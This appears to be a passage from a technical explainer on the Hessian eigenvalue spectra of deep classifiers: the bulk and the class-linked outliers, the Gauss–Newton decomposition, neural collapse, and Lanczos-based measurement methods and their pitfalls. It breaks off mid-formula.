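# Outliers and bulk in the Hessian spectra of deep networks, and their link to neural collapse

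## Curvature, Hessians and neural collapse

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, often millions of them, to lower its training loss, a number that measures how badly its outputs fit the training data. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss with respect to all the parameters. It describes how the loss curves around the current parameter values. In networks trained to sort inputs into classes, nearly all of the Hessian's eigenvalues lie close to zero. A few lie far from the rest, and their number often equals the number of classes.

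Researchers first saw this pattern in networks with a few thousand parameters, and later in networks with tens of millions. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, traced it to averages of gradients over the examples of each class. Garrod and Keating (2026), in *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, derived it from neural collapse, a late stage of training at which a network represents all the examples of a class in nearly the same way. Both accounts use a modest amount of calculus and linear algebra.

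### Steep and flat directions

A classifier has K classes and n training examples per class. Its P parameters form a list θ, and its output on one example is a list z of K scores, one per class. The label y is a list of K numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The loss on one example is ℓ(z, y), and the training loss ℒ(θ) is the average of ℓ over all Kn examples.

For a small change Δ in the parameters, the second-order Taylor expansion gives

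```
ℒ(θ + Δ)  ≈  ℒ(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ Δᵀ Hess Δ
```

Here g is the gradient, the list of first derivatives of ℒ, and Hess is the P × P matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the second derivative of ℒ with respect to parameters a and b. An eigenvector of Hess is a direction v that Hess only scales, so that Hess v = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. Hess is symmetric because the order of differentiation doesn't matter, so it has P eigenvectors at right angles to one another.

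Each eigenvalue λ of the Hessian measures the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. At a point where the gradient is zero, moving a small distance s along an eigenvector of length one changes the loss by about ½λs². The loss rises steeply if λ is large and positive, barely changes if λ is near zero, and falls if λ is negative, in which case the point is not a minimum. The spectrum is the full set of these eigenvalues.

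The smallest network that shows both a wall and flat ground has two weights, a and b. It receives the input 1, multiplies it by a and then by b, and should output 1, so its loss is ½(ab − 1)². At a = b = 1 the loss is zero and

```
Hess = | 1  1 |
       | 1  1 |
```

The Hessian has eigenvalue 2 along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and eigenvalue 0 along (1, −1)/√2. A step of length 0.1 in the steep direction raises both weights to about 1.071 and the output to 1.146. The loss becomes 0.0107, close to the 0.01 that the quadratic formula predicts. A step of the same length in the flat direction raises one weight and lowers the other, so their product falls only to 0.995 and the loss is 0.0000125. This direction is flat because the network has two weights but the data constrain only their product.

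The range over which the loss is approximately quadratic depends on the network. Tang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Quadratic Loss*, trained six models with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, and examined the loss along the direction of the optimiser's step. They found a core around a low point where the loss is nearly quadratic, surrounded by a wall where it climbs much faster. In one model, the core had shrunk to about the width of a single training step. Hessian eigenvalues measure curvature at one point in parameter space, so they are not enough to support conclusions about a whole valley.

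### Squared loss and cross-entropy

The squared loss is ℓ = ½‖z − y‖², half the squared distance between the output z and the label y. Its first derivative with respect to z is the error z − y, and its second derivative is the identity matrix I for every z.

Cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, first turns the outputs into probabilities with the softmax function,

```
pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))
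```

and then takes ℓ = −log q, where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The first derivative with respect to the outputs is again an error, p − y. The second derivative is the matrix S = diag(p) − ppᵀ, in which diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With two classes and p = (0.9, 0.1), this works out as

```
S = |  0.09  −0.09 |
    | −0.09   0.09 |
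```

with eigenvalues 0.18 and 0. Push the probability of the correct class up to 0.99 and the larger eigenvalue drops to about 0.02. So a classifier under cross-entropy loses curvature as it grows confident, while under squared loss this factor never changes. The zero eigenvalue is permanent, because adding the same number to every output leaves all the probabilities as they were.

The two losses also differ in where training ends up. Squared loss reaches its minimum when the outputs equal the labels, which are finite, whereas cross-entropy only approaches zero as the gap between the correct output and the others grows without limit. Most training adds regularisation, a penalty on the size of the weights, which limits the outputs under either loss. Garrod and Keating, following Papyan, leave this penalty out when they form the Hessian. This doesn't affect the shape of the spectrum, because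 a penalty proportional to the squared length of θ adds the same constant to every eigenvalue.

Papyan measured networks trained with cross-entropy. Garrod and Keating prove their main theorems for squared loss and treat cross-entropy separately. The loss affects how the outliers group.

### The two parts of the Hessian

The parameters influence the loss only through the outputs, and the chain rule turns this fact into a useful split of the Hessian. Let J be the K × P table of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and let r be the error, z − y or p − y depending on the loss. For one example the gradient of ℓ is Jᵀr. To get second derivatives, differentiate this product once more. The parameters appear in it twice, inside r and inside J, so the product rule yields two terms. Averaged over all examples, they are

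```
G = average of  Jᵀ S J
E = average of  r₁ ∇²z₁ + … + r_K ∇²z_K
Hess = G + E
```

where S is the second derivative of ℓ with respect to the outputs (the identity under squared loss, diag(p) − ppᵀ under cross-entropy) and ∇²zₖ is the Hessian of the k-th output. G thus uses only first derivatives of the outputs. E uses their second derivatives, and the remaining errors act as its weights. Textbooks call this the generalised Gauss–Newton decomposition, and under cross-entropy G is also the Fisher information matrix of statistics. Since S has no negative eigenvalues, neither has G. Whenever the Hessian of a trained network has negative eigenvalues, E is responsible for them.

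In the network with two weights the parts are

```
G = | b²  ab |        E = (ab − 1) × | 0  1 |
    | ab  a² |                       | 1  0 |
```

Partway through training, at a = b = ½, the error is −¾. G then has eigenvalues ½ and 0, E has ¾ and −¾, and the full Hessian has ¾ and −¼, so the loss still curves downward in one direction. At a = b = 1, the error and E are both zero, so the Hessian equals G.

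The diagonal entries of E are zero because the output ab is linear in a when b is fixed, and linear in b when a is fixed, and the second derivative of a linear function is zero. Garrod and Keating apply the same observation to larger networks. They show that the E part of the layer-wise Hessian, the block of the Hessian that belongs to the weights of one layer, is exactly zero when the activation functions are piecewise linear. One such function is the common ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. E is then nonzero only in the blocks that link different layers, and at the optimum of their squared-loss model it shrinks there too as the regularisation weakens.

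With squared loss, E becomes negligible once a network fits its data, because the errors go to zero while S stays fixed. With cross-entropy, small errors alone do not make E small relative to G, because G shrinks at the same rate. The absolute values of the entries of p − y sum to 2(1 − q), and Tang and colleagues show that the largest eigenvalue of S is also at most 2(1 − q). The whole Hessian therefore tends to zero as q approaches 1, provided that the derivatives of the outputs stay bounded. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) contains a similar proof that the Hessian's largest eigenvalue vanishes as a network comes to fit its data perfectly.

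Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, gave another reason for dropping E. If the errors of individual examples are uncorrelated with the second derivatives of the outputs, the terms of E cancel in the average. Whether this assumption holds for trained networks has to be measured. Papyan later removed G and E in turn from the Hessian of a trained network and found that the outliers disappeared when he removed G.

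G also accounts for much of the flatness. Under cross-entropy, each example can contribute at most K − 1 nonzero directions to G, because S has at least one zero eigenvalue. VGG11, an image classifier that Papyan measured, has 28 million parameters, and a typical training set for it holds 50,000 images in ten classes. G then has at most 450,000 nonzero eigenvalues, so more than 98 per cent of its spectrum is exactly zero. That limit is still far above ten, but Sagun and colleagues suggested that G should have only about K sizeable eigenvalues if examples of the same class differ little from one another. Neural collapse is a precise version of that idea.

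### Kronecker products

A layer multiplies the feature vector h of an example by a weight matrix W. The gradient of the loss with respect to W is the matrix δhᵀ, where δ is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Flattening this matrix row by row gives the Kronecker product δ ⊗ h.

In general A ⊗ B replaces every entry of A by that entry times the whole of B. For lists, (1, 2) ⊗ (3, 4) = (3, 4, 6, 8). For two matrices of size 2 × 2,

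```
| 2  0 |     | 1  1 |     | 2  2  0  0 |
| 0  1 |  ⊗  | 1  1 |  =  | 2  2  0  0 |
                          | 0  0  1  1 |
                          | 0  0  1  1 |
```

The later arguments use one property of this product. If u is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue α, and v is an eigenvector of B with eigenvalue β, then u ⊗ v is an eigenvector of A ⊗ B with eigenvalue αβ, because (A ⊗ B)(u ⊗ v) = (Au) ⊗ (Bv) = αβ (u ⊗ v). In the example, the left factor has eigenvalues 2 and 1 and the right has 2 and 0, so the 4 × 4 matrix has eigenvalues 4, 2, 0 and 0. The eigenvector for 4 is (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 1) = (1, 1, 0, 0).

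If each factor has K nonzero eigenvalues, where K is the number of classes, their Kronecker product has K². The count K² can therefore appear in a network's spectrum even though no one designed the network to produce it.

### Neural collapse

A network can classify every training example correctly long before its loss stops falling. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied training beyond that point, using three network architectures and seven standard image-classification datasets. They repeatedly found the same geometry in the last layer and the features that enter it. The features of each class drew together around their average, called the class mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, spread out as far from one another as possible, and the weights of the last layer lined up with them.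 As a result, the network came to classify each example by finding the nearest class mean.

Later work found the same tendency in earlier layers, under the name of deep neural collapse. Súkeník, Mondelli and Lampert (2023), in *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model*, define it for a given layer by three properties, and Garrod and Keating adopt the definition with a slightly looser third condition:

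- The features merge. Every example of class c has the same feature vector, equal to the class mean μ_c.
- The means form a frame. The K class means have equal length and stand at right angles to one another.
- The weights align. Each row of the layer's weight matrix is zero or points along one of the class means. Garrod and Keating require only that each row be a combination of the class means.

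Súkeník and colleagues state the first two properties for features either before or after the ReLU. They also note that real networks approach all three properties during training but never meet them exactly. This gap matters when comparing an exact theorem with a measured spectrum.

The 2020 observation and the later definition seem to disagree about the shape of the frame. The disagreement disappears once one keeps track of the centre. For three classes, an orthogonal frame is

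```
μ₁ = (1, 0, 0)     μ₂ = (0, 1, 0)     μ₃ = (0, 0, 1)
```

These vectors have length 1, meet at 90 degrees and span three dimensions. Their average is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). Subtract it from each, and the result is a simplex frame:

```
( ⅔, −⅓, −⅓)     (−⅓,  ⅔, −⅓)     (−⅓, −⅓,  ⅔)
```

The new vectors sum to zero, so they lie in a plane. The angle between each pair is 120 degrees, the largest equal angle possible for three vectors. Rescaled to length 1, their coordinates in the plane are (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2).

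For K classes, the cosine between any two vectors of a simplex frame is −1/(K − 1). With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees, close to the 90 degrees of an orthogonal frame. The difference in dimension matters more. A simplex frame spans K − 1 dimensions instead of K, which changes the number of outliers that a theory of the Hessian predicts.

ReLU gives one reason to expect an orthogonal frame inside a network. After a ReLU, all features are zero or positive, so two feature vectors can be at most 90 degrees apart, and the most widely separated vectors are orthogonal. A simplex appears only after one subtracts the mean.

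In 2020 it was unclear why training should lead to such a state, since neither loss contains a term for symmetry. Much of the theory that followed uses the unconstrained feature model, which treats the features entering the last layers as free variables and optimises them directly. In 2023 Súkeník and colleagues proved for such a model, with two classes and squared loss, that deep neural collapse is the best solution unless the regularisation is too strong. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* that, for both of these widely used architectures, the parameters with the lowest regularised loss give approximately collapsed features, and that the approximation improves as the network gets deeper. These theorems concern the best possible parameters, which training is not guaranteed to find.

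Stronger collapse on the training set can also accompany worse performance on test data or on a new task, as *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports in several settings.

### A typical spectrum for ten classes

The Hessian of a network the size of VGG11, trained on ten classes, has about 28 million eigenvalues. A histogram of them needs a logarithmic vertical axis, because otherwise the few large eigenvalues would be invisible beside the millions near zero. Papyan draws the general shape in a schematic that he applies to many networks, but he warns that individual plots depart from it.

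The bulk is a tall, continuous-looking heap around zero that contains almost all the eigenvalues, including some small negative ones that persist after hundreds of passes through the training data. A group of K(K − 1) = 90 somewhat larger eigenvalues lies to its right. These may appear as separate spikes or merge into a low hump called the mini-bulk, and they are often hard to see in a plain histogram of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The next K − 1 = 9 eigenvalues are isolated outliers farther to the right, and are usually easy to see. The largest eigenvalue lies well beyond those nine.

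## How the spectrum of a large network is computed

VGG11 has 28 million parameters, so its Hessian has 28 million squared entries, about 7.8 × 10¹⁴. At four bytes each, they would take up 3.1 petabytes. Symmetry halves that, but the remaining entries would still fill more than 19,000 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A full eigenvalue decomposition would also be slow, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the matrix size and would be roughly 2 × 10²² here. A vector with one entry per parameter needs only 112 megabytes, so all the practical methods keep some vectors in memory and use the Hessian only by multiplying it with them.

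### Hessian-vector products

A backward pass is the standard procedure for computing the gradient g, at a small multiple of the cost of evaluating the loss. To multiply the Hessian by a vector v, run one backward pass and take the dot product g · v. This is a single number that depends on the parameters, so a second backward pass can differentiate it while v stays constant:

```
gradient of (g · v)  =  Hess v
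```

In the network with two weights, g = ((ab − 1)b, (ab − 1)a). For v = (1, 0), the dot product of g and v is ab² − b, and its derivatives with respect to a and b are b² and 2ab − 1. At a = b = 1 both derivatives equal 1, which gives the first column of the Hessian, (1, 1), without computing the second.

A second route uses ordinary gradients only. Move the parameters a small distance ε along v, then the same distance the other way, and compare:

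```
Hess v  ≈  ( g(θ + εv) − g(θ − εv) ) / 2ε
```

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) uses this method for language models too large for one GPU. *HessFormer* (2025), which presents a tool for such models, reports that the usual software for splitting a model across machines breaks the chain of derivatives that a second backward pass needs. With either method, one Hessian-vector product over the whole training set takes as much compute as a few ordinary gradient computations, so the number of products is a natural measure of the total compute.

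### Power iteration and deflation

The simplest use of these products finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value:

```
start:    v = random vector of length one
repeat:   w = Hess v
          λ = v · w
          v = w / (length of w)
```

Each multiplication by the Hessian scales the component of v along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so v gradually aligns with the eigenvector whose eigenvalue, λ₁, is largest in absolute value. Each step multiplies the size of every other component, relative to the λ₁ component, by at most |λ₂/λ₁|, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value.

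Once λ₁ and its eigenvector u₁ have converged, deflation removes them by replacing every product Hess v with Hess v − λ₁(u₁ · v)u₁. This sets that eigenvalue to zero and leaves the others unchanged, and the iteration then starts again. Papyan uses a variant that carries K vectors at once and makes them orthogonal after each round, so that they do not all converge to the same eigenvector. With ten classes and 128 rounds, this takes 1,280 products.

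A 4 × 4 matrix with eigenvalues 8, 1, 0 and −1 is enough to watch the method work and then fail. In the coordinates of its own eigenvectors the matrix is diagonal, so multiplying by it just multiplies the four entries by 8, 1, 0 and −1. Leaving out the rescaling, power iteration from (1, 1, 1, 1) gives

```
(1, 1, 1, 1)  →  (8, 1, 0, −1)  →  (64, 1, 0, 1)  →  (512, 1, 0, −1)
```

and the successive estimates of λ are 2, 7.76 and 7.996. After deflation the eigenvalues are 0, 1, 0 and −1. The iteration now flips between (0, 1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0, 1) for ever, and the estimate stays at 0, because 1 and −1 are equally large. The bulk of a real Hessian is full of such near-ties. Power iteration is a good tool for outliers and close to useless for everything else.

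### The Lanczos method

Power iteration discards every vector but the latest. The Lanczos method combines all of them, and with m products it compresses the Hessian into an m × m table T:

```
start:    q₁ = random vector of length one,  β₀ = 0
for j = 1 … m:
          w = Hess qⱼ − βⱼ₋₁ qⱼ₋₁
          αⱼ = qⱼ · w
          w = w − αⱼ qⱼ
          βⱼ = length of w
          qⱼ₊₁ = w / βⱼ
output:   T, with α₁ … αₘ on the diagonal and β₁ … βₘ₋₁ on either side
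```

T is small enough for an ordinary eigenvalue routine. Each of its eigenvalues, called Ritz values, represents a group of Hessian eigenvalues. Its weight, the squared first entry of the matching eigenvector of T, estimates the share of the spectrum in that group.

On the same 4 × 4 matrix, start from q₁ = (½, ½, ½, ½). The product is (4, ½, 0, −½), so α₁ = 2. Subtracting 2q₁ leaves (3, −½, −1, −1½), whose length is β₁ = 3.54, and the second product gives α₂ = 5.6. Hence

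```
T = | 2     3.54 |
    | 3.54  5.6  |
```

with eigenvalues 7.77 and −0.17 and weights 0.27 and 0.73. The truth is one eigenvalue at 8, a share of 0.25, and three that average 0, a share of 0.75. So two products have already found the outlier and summarised the bulk as a single lump. A third product moves the outlier to 8.00 and splits the lump into 0.77 and −0.85.

In *Deep Curvature Suite*, Granziol, Wan and Garipov (2019) use their software package to correct a common belief that m Lanczos steps return the m largest eigenvalues. In the example, the two largest eigenvalues are 8 and 1, but two steps produced no estimate near 1.

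The weights give a density because the starting vector is random. An eigenvalue's true weight in the calculation is (q₁ · u)², the squared overlap of the starting vector q₁ with the eigenvector u. For a random direction in P dimensions, this averages 1/P for every eigenvector. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) replace each Ritz value with a narrow Gaussian scaled by its weight, then average the curves over several random starts, completing a procedure called stochastic Lanczos quadrature. They prove that the random error shrinks as P grows, and Papyan uses only one start. However, an individual overlap varies widely around 1/P, so a single start gives a poor estimate of the height of an isolated peak, although an outlier's position becomes reliable long before its height does.

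To check the method, Ghorbani and colleagues computed every eigenvalue of a network with 15,910 parameters. With 90 steps and ten starts, the area between the estimated and exact curves was 0.0012, compared with an area of about 1 under each curve. The method takes longer on larger networks. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, 90 steps took about 20 hours for a ResNet-18, half as long as training it. A network with 27 million parameters took three days.

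In exact arithmetic the vectors q₁, q₂, … are orthogonal, but on a computer rounding errors make them lose orthogonality, and eigenvalues that the method has already found reappear as "ghosts". Subtracting from each new vector its overlap with all the earlier ones prevents this, but requires keeping them all in memory. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, omits this step and stores three vectors instead of m, so the calculation fits on one GPU. Ghosts barely affect a density but would distort a count of outliers, so it helps that Papyan computes the K largest eigenvalues separately, deflates them, and runs Lanczos on what remains.

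### Why Papyan took the logarithm of G

The Gaussian bumps limit what a plain histogram can show. With 128 steps, the width (standard deviation) of Papyan's bumps is about 0.27 per cent of the range from the smallest eigenvalue to the largest. In a network with 28 million parameters, the bulk has nearly all the weight and an outlier has about one part in 28 million. A Gaussian falls that far below its peak almost six widths from its centre, so the smoothed bulk hides any outlier closer to it than about 1.6 per cent of the range. Even ninety eigenvalues close together, as in a mini-bulk for ten classes, must be five widths away to be visible.

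Deflating the top K eigenvalues helps, because the range shrinks and the bumps shrink with it, but taking logarithms of the eigenvalues helps much more. Suppose G has eigenvalues of 10, 0.1 and 0.001. On a linear axis from 0 to 10, the last two lie in the first one per cent, while on a base-10 logarithmic axis the three sit at 1, −1 and −3. There is no need to form the matrix log G, because it has the same eigenvectors as G and its eigenvalues are the logarithms of G's. Papyan runs Lanczos on G, takes the logarithm of each Ritz value, and then applies the smoothing. For a VGG11 trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, this separated the eigenvalues of G into three groups, two of them too sparse to identify with confidence in a plain histogram.

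Small eigenvalues converge late with this method, so Papyan raised the number of steps from 128 or 256 to 2,048. The many zero eigenvalues have no logarithm, so in some plots he added a constant of 10⁻⁵, which creates an artificial bump at that value. Negative eigenvalues have no real logarithm either. This is not a problem for G, but for E he had to use absolute values, which fold the negative half of the spectrum onto the positive half.

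### How a measurement can mislead

Running too few Lanczos steps can create false structure in the estimated spectrum as well as hide real structure. Papyan (2018) attributes a clean gap between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ in one of his plots to an insufficient number of steps. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) give the rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. They found larger errors for the Hessian than for G, and suggest that having to resolve large negative eigenvalues too roughly halves the effective number of steps.

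Every matrix-vector product must also use the same matrix. Dropout, random image flips and a changing order of the data all alter the loss between products. Ghorbani and colleagues warn that it is then unclear which matrix the calculation describes. They and Papyan remove all such randomness.

Computing the spectrum on only part of the data changes it little, at least for language models. Granziol and Juarev saw no meaningful change in the spectrum of a model with 160 million parameters when they used 30 times as much text, and Meterez and colleagues found no significant difference between 10 million and 100 million tokens. Training on fewer examples, however, produces a different network. It also lowers the upper limit on the number of nonzero eigenvalues of G, from 450,000 for the full training set to 12,240 for the 136 images per class in Papyan's log-spectrum experiment.

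Papyan found that the Hessians of the training and test losses differ clearly in magnitude, even when each is averaged over its own number of examples, so one cannot substitute for the other. Some difference is expected under cross-entropy, because curvature shrinks where the network is confident and correct, which happens more often on training examples.

Weight decay, the usual penalty on the size of the weights, would add its coefficient to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. This shift is invisible on a linear axis, but on a logarithmic one it would collapse all the structure below the coefficient into a single spike. Papyan trained with a coefficient of 5 × 10⁻⁴ but left the penalty out of the Hessian. The eigenvalues of the resulting Hessian can be as low as −5 × 10⁻⁴ even at a minimum of the penalised loss, so small negative values do not show that training stopped short of a minimum.

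Batch normalisation layers rescale features by their mean and variance. In training mode, they calculate these from the current batch, so the loss on one image depends on the other images in the batch. In test mode, they use stored averages. Papyan always measured in test mode and found about K outliers. Ghorbani and colleagues, who define the loss batch by batch, found that batch normalisation largely suppresses the outliers, and that they return in a network trained with statistics from the full dataset. The choice of mode may well explain part of this disagreement, and a spectrum is hard to interpret if the mode isn't reported.

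The ReLU has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Automatic differentiation misses this jump because it assigns the ReLU a second derivative of zero everywhere. The finite-difference formula detects the jump, but the value it gives depends on the step ε. At the kink, the second difference of max(x, 0) is 1/ε, which is 100 for ε = 0.01 and 1,000 for ε = 0.001. Farther than ε from the kink, it is zero. Granziol and Juarev prove that, for smooth functions, a second difference is a weighted average of the curvature over the interval it spans. The kink affects E far more than G, which needs only first derivatives, so it is mainly a concern for the bulk.

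Finite differences can also hide the outliers if ε is poorly chosen. If ε is too large, the formula averages the curvature over too long a step, and if it is too small, rounding errors swamp the difference between the two gradients. In Granziol and Juarev's tests, isolated outliers were clear for ε between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. At 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻², they disappeared and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

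### Transformers and language models

According to *HessFormer*, no public work until 2025 had reported the full Hessian spectrum of a model with more than 7 billion parameters. *HessFormer* runs stochastic Lanczos quadrature across the GPUs of one machine and handles models with up to 70 billion parameters. Granziol and Juarev extended the calculation to several machines and reported a spectrum for OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model. On a model with 32 billion parameters, their Hessian-vector products took 22 seconds, compared with 90 for *HessFormer*. *WinQ* (2026), a method for training language models at low numerical precision, uses the same Lanczos procedure, started from vectors of random +1s and −1s.

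Measurements on larger models have used fewer steps. Meterez and colleagues kept to a smaller model, with 150 million parameters, and ran 1,200 steps. They found that accuracy declined after about 100 steps unless they kept all the earlier vectors, which took 750 gigabytes spread over 16 GPUs. The last column below applies their 1/m² rule to each measurement. The rule makes Papyan's measurement look better than it is, because some of its steps were wasted on ghost eigenvalues.

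| Measurement | Parameters | Lanczos steps | Smallest resolvable fraction of the largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues, image classifier | 27 million | 90 | 1/8,100 |
| Papyan, VGG11, plain spectrum | 28 million | 128 | 1/16,000 |
| Papyan, VGG11, log spectrum | 28 million | 2,048 | 1/4,200,000 |
| Meterez and colleagues, language model | 150 million | 1,200 | 1/1,400,000 |
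| Granziol and Juarev, language model | 120 billion | 10 | 1/100 |

Ten steps give ten Ritz values, which are too few to show whether the number of outliers in the 120-billion-parameter model's spectrum follows the number of classes. A language model chooses its next token from a vocabulary, so each token is in effect a class, and even the small vocabulary in Meterez and colleagues' experiment has 8,192 tokens. The ten values do show how far the curvature extends above and below zero.

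## What the measurements show from initialisation to convergence

### Small networks and Gaussian clusters

The first networks studied in this line of work were small enough to calculate every eigenvalue exactly. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Sagun, Bottou and LeCun (2016) drew points from two Gaussian clouds in the plane, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers to classify them. The networks ranged from 18 to 434 parameters. After training, two eigenvalues stood apart from the rest, and the extra parameters of the larger networks only added eigenvalues at or near zero. The pattern was the same with squared loss as with cross-entropy.

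They then kept the centres fixed and widened the clouds until they overlapped. The top two eigenvalues grew by more than they had varied across 5,000 runs from different starting points. The weights had about the same length in every case, so larger weights cannot fully explain the growth. Another possible explanation is that, with cross-entropy, S stays large in the overlap because the network cannot make confident predictions there.

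With only two classes, a count of two could be a coincidence. In 2017 Sagun and colleagues therefore used 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 clusters in 100 dimensions, and a network with two hidden layers of 30 units, which has between 4,022 and 5,510 parameters depending on K. In their main plot, the number of eigenvalues above a visible gap equals the number of clusters exactly. Their appendix is less tidy, because the count depends on where one draws the line. They tried three rules: cut at the largest difference between neighbouring eigenvalues, cut at the largest ratio, or cut at the elbow where the ordered curve flattens out. For ReLU networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, the rules gave these counts:

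| Clusters | Largest difference | Largest ratio | Elbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| 20 | 4 | 21 | 21 |
| 50 | 50 | 51 | 49 |

Across the 15 ReLU runs in the appendix, the elbow rule is exact in six and within one in 13. The difference rule is also exact in six but within one in only 11, and the ratio rule is never exact. The elbow rule is the most accurate but also the most subjective, since someone who expects ten outliers can usually find an elbow near ten. With tanh, a smooth activation function, the count barely changed with the number of clusters. The difference rule gave 2, 2, 2 and 3 outliers for 2, 5, 10 and 20 clusters. So even in the experiments that made the "K outliers" rule famous, it holds only for the ReLU networks, and usually to within one.

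Network size affected the large eigenvalues much less than the data did. Using 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Sagun and colleagues varied the hidden layer from 10 to 70 units, which increased the number of parameters from about 8,000 to about 56,000. The distribution of the large eigenvalues kept the same shape. Training with batches of 512 examples per gradient step produced larger outliers than training with batches of 10, but the same number of them.

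Nearly ten years later, Arjevani (2026) returned to the same Gaussian clusters in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, whose title deliberately repeats the one from 2016. Arjevani notes that the bulk near zero persists when the examples far outnumber the parameters, where the limit on the number of nonzero eigenvalues of G does not restrict the spectrum. Too little data therefore explains only part of the flatness.

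Arjevani's explanation starts from a nearby configuration with much more symmetry, in which many eigenvalues are equal. Moving back to the original network breaks the symmetry and splits them. For 15 clusters, an eigenvalue that occurs 14 times splits into 14 outliers. The symmetric configuration has 29 eigenvalues well away from zero, so the number of outliers again depends on which gap in the spectrum one uses as the cutoff.

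The same work includes a regression problem without classes, in which the network learns to sum the positive parts of its d inputs. The Hessian still has outliers, and their number is of order d. The evidence linking outliers to classes is therefore that their number follows K in classification, not that they are present.

### VGG11 and ResNet18

In 2018, Papyan tested whether any of this holds in networks of realistic size. He trained the image classifiers VGG11 and ResNet18 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes). For each combination of network and dataset, he tried 100 learning rates and kept the one with the lowest final test error.

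The measured spectra had both a bulk and outliers. Papyan is right to be cautious when he writes that the number of outliers is "arguably" the number of classes, K. He extracts the top K eigenvalues separately, so his plots show K separately drawn eigenvalues whatever the spectrum looks like. The plots made without that step are better evidence, and for a ResNet18 on MNIST, their outliers line up with the extracted eigenvalues. The version of the VGG11 plots that Papyan published in 2020 shows that the pattern holds with 5,000 times as many parameters as in the Gaussian experiments, but it doesn't show whether the number of outliers changes with K, because every dataset has ten classes.

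Papyan's networks still had some negative eigenvalues even after two cuts in the learning rate. In the small networks, the negative eigenvalues were orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers, but this is not clear on ImageNet. For a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the absolute values of the negative eigenvalues summed to 0.434, while the positive eigenvalues summed to 0.449. The sums of squares, which give large eigenvalues more weight, were 0.025 for the negative eigenvalues and 0.036 for the positive ones. On CIFAR-10, the positive eigenvalues dominated, with a sum of squares of 0.179 compared with 0.025 for the negative ones.

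Their explanation is that a network can fit CIFAR-10 perfectly but not ImageNet. This agrees with the role of E, which depends on the remaining errors and is the only source of negative eigenvalues. In a ReLU network, the within-layer blocks of E are zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero. A nonzero E must therefore have negative eigenvalues, and the full Hessian has none only where G outweighs E.

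Papyan's measurements of E fit this. For a VGG11 on MNIST test images, the spectrum of E was almost perfectly symmetric around zero. Its density fell off roughly as |λ| to the power −2.7, or by a factor of about 6.5 each time |λ| doubled. A second estimate, made on a logarithmic scale, gave −2.2, so the exponent is uncertain. Both estimates rule out the semicircle law, which some theorists had assumed for E. That law is the textbook distribution for a symmetric random matrix, and it ends at a sharp edge.

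The measurements also show that E was never negligible next to G in Papyan's networks, and was sometimes larger. This contradicts Sagun and colleagues' reason for ignoring E, which was that its terms should cancel in the average. The Hessian's outliers remain visible because E has no outliers of its own.

The Hessians of the training and test losses both have outliers, but their bulks have different origins. On the training data, the bulk of G is much smaller than that of E, and the upper edge of the Hessian's bulk comes from E. On the test data, the two bulks are of similar size, and the upper edge comes from G. A result about the upper edge of the bulk in one Hessian therefore may not hold for the other.

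### The first few hundred steps

Much of the flatness exists before training. For the three-layer networks in the Gaussian experiments, Arjevani proves that the share of eigenvalues near zero at random initialisation tends to one as the hidden layers widen. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun found that the spectrum of an untrained network also depends on the data, and differs greatly between MNIST and random patterns.

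The negative part of the spectrum changes fastest. Ghorbani and colleagues tracked the Hessian spectrum of a ResNet-32 with 460,000 parameters as it trained on CIFAR-10. At the start, large negative eigenvalues dominated the spectrum. After 400 steps, less than 1 per cent of the run, they had disappeared and the overall shape had settled. From then on, more than 99.99 per cent of the eigenvalues lay close to zero.

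In networks without batch normalisation, the large isolated eigenvalues also appeared early. A theorem of Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, which Sagun and colleagues quote, shows why an outlier might emerge suddenly even if its cause grows smoothly. Take N random vectors in M dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is ℓ. Let α = M/N, with M at least as large as N. When both numbers are large, the eigenvalues of the average of the vectors' outer products form a bulk that ends at (1 + √α)², and the largest eigenvalue is

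```
if ℓ < 1 + √α:    (1 + √α)²,  the edge of the bulk
if ℓ > 1 + √α:    ℓ (1 + α/(ℓ − 1)),  outside the bulk
```

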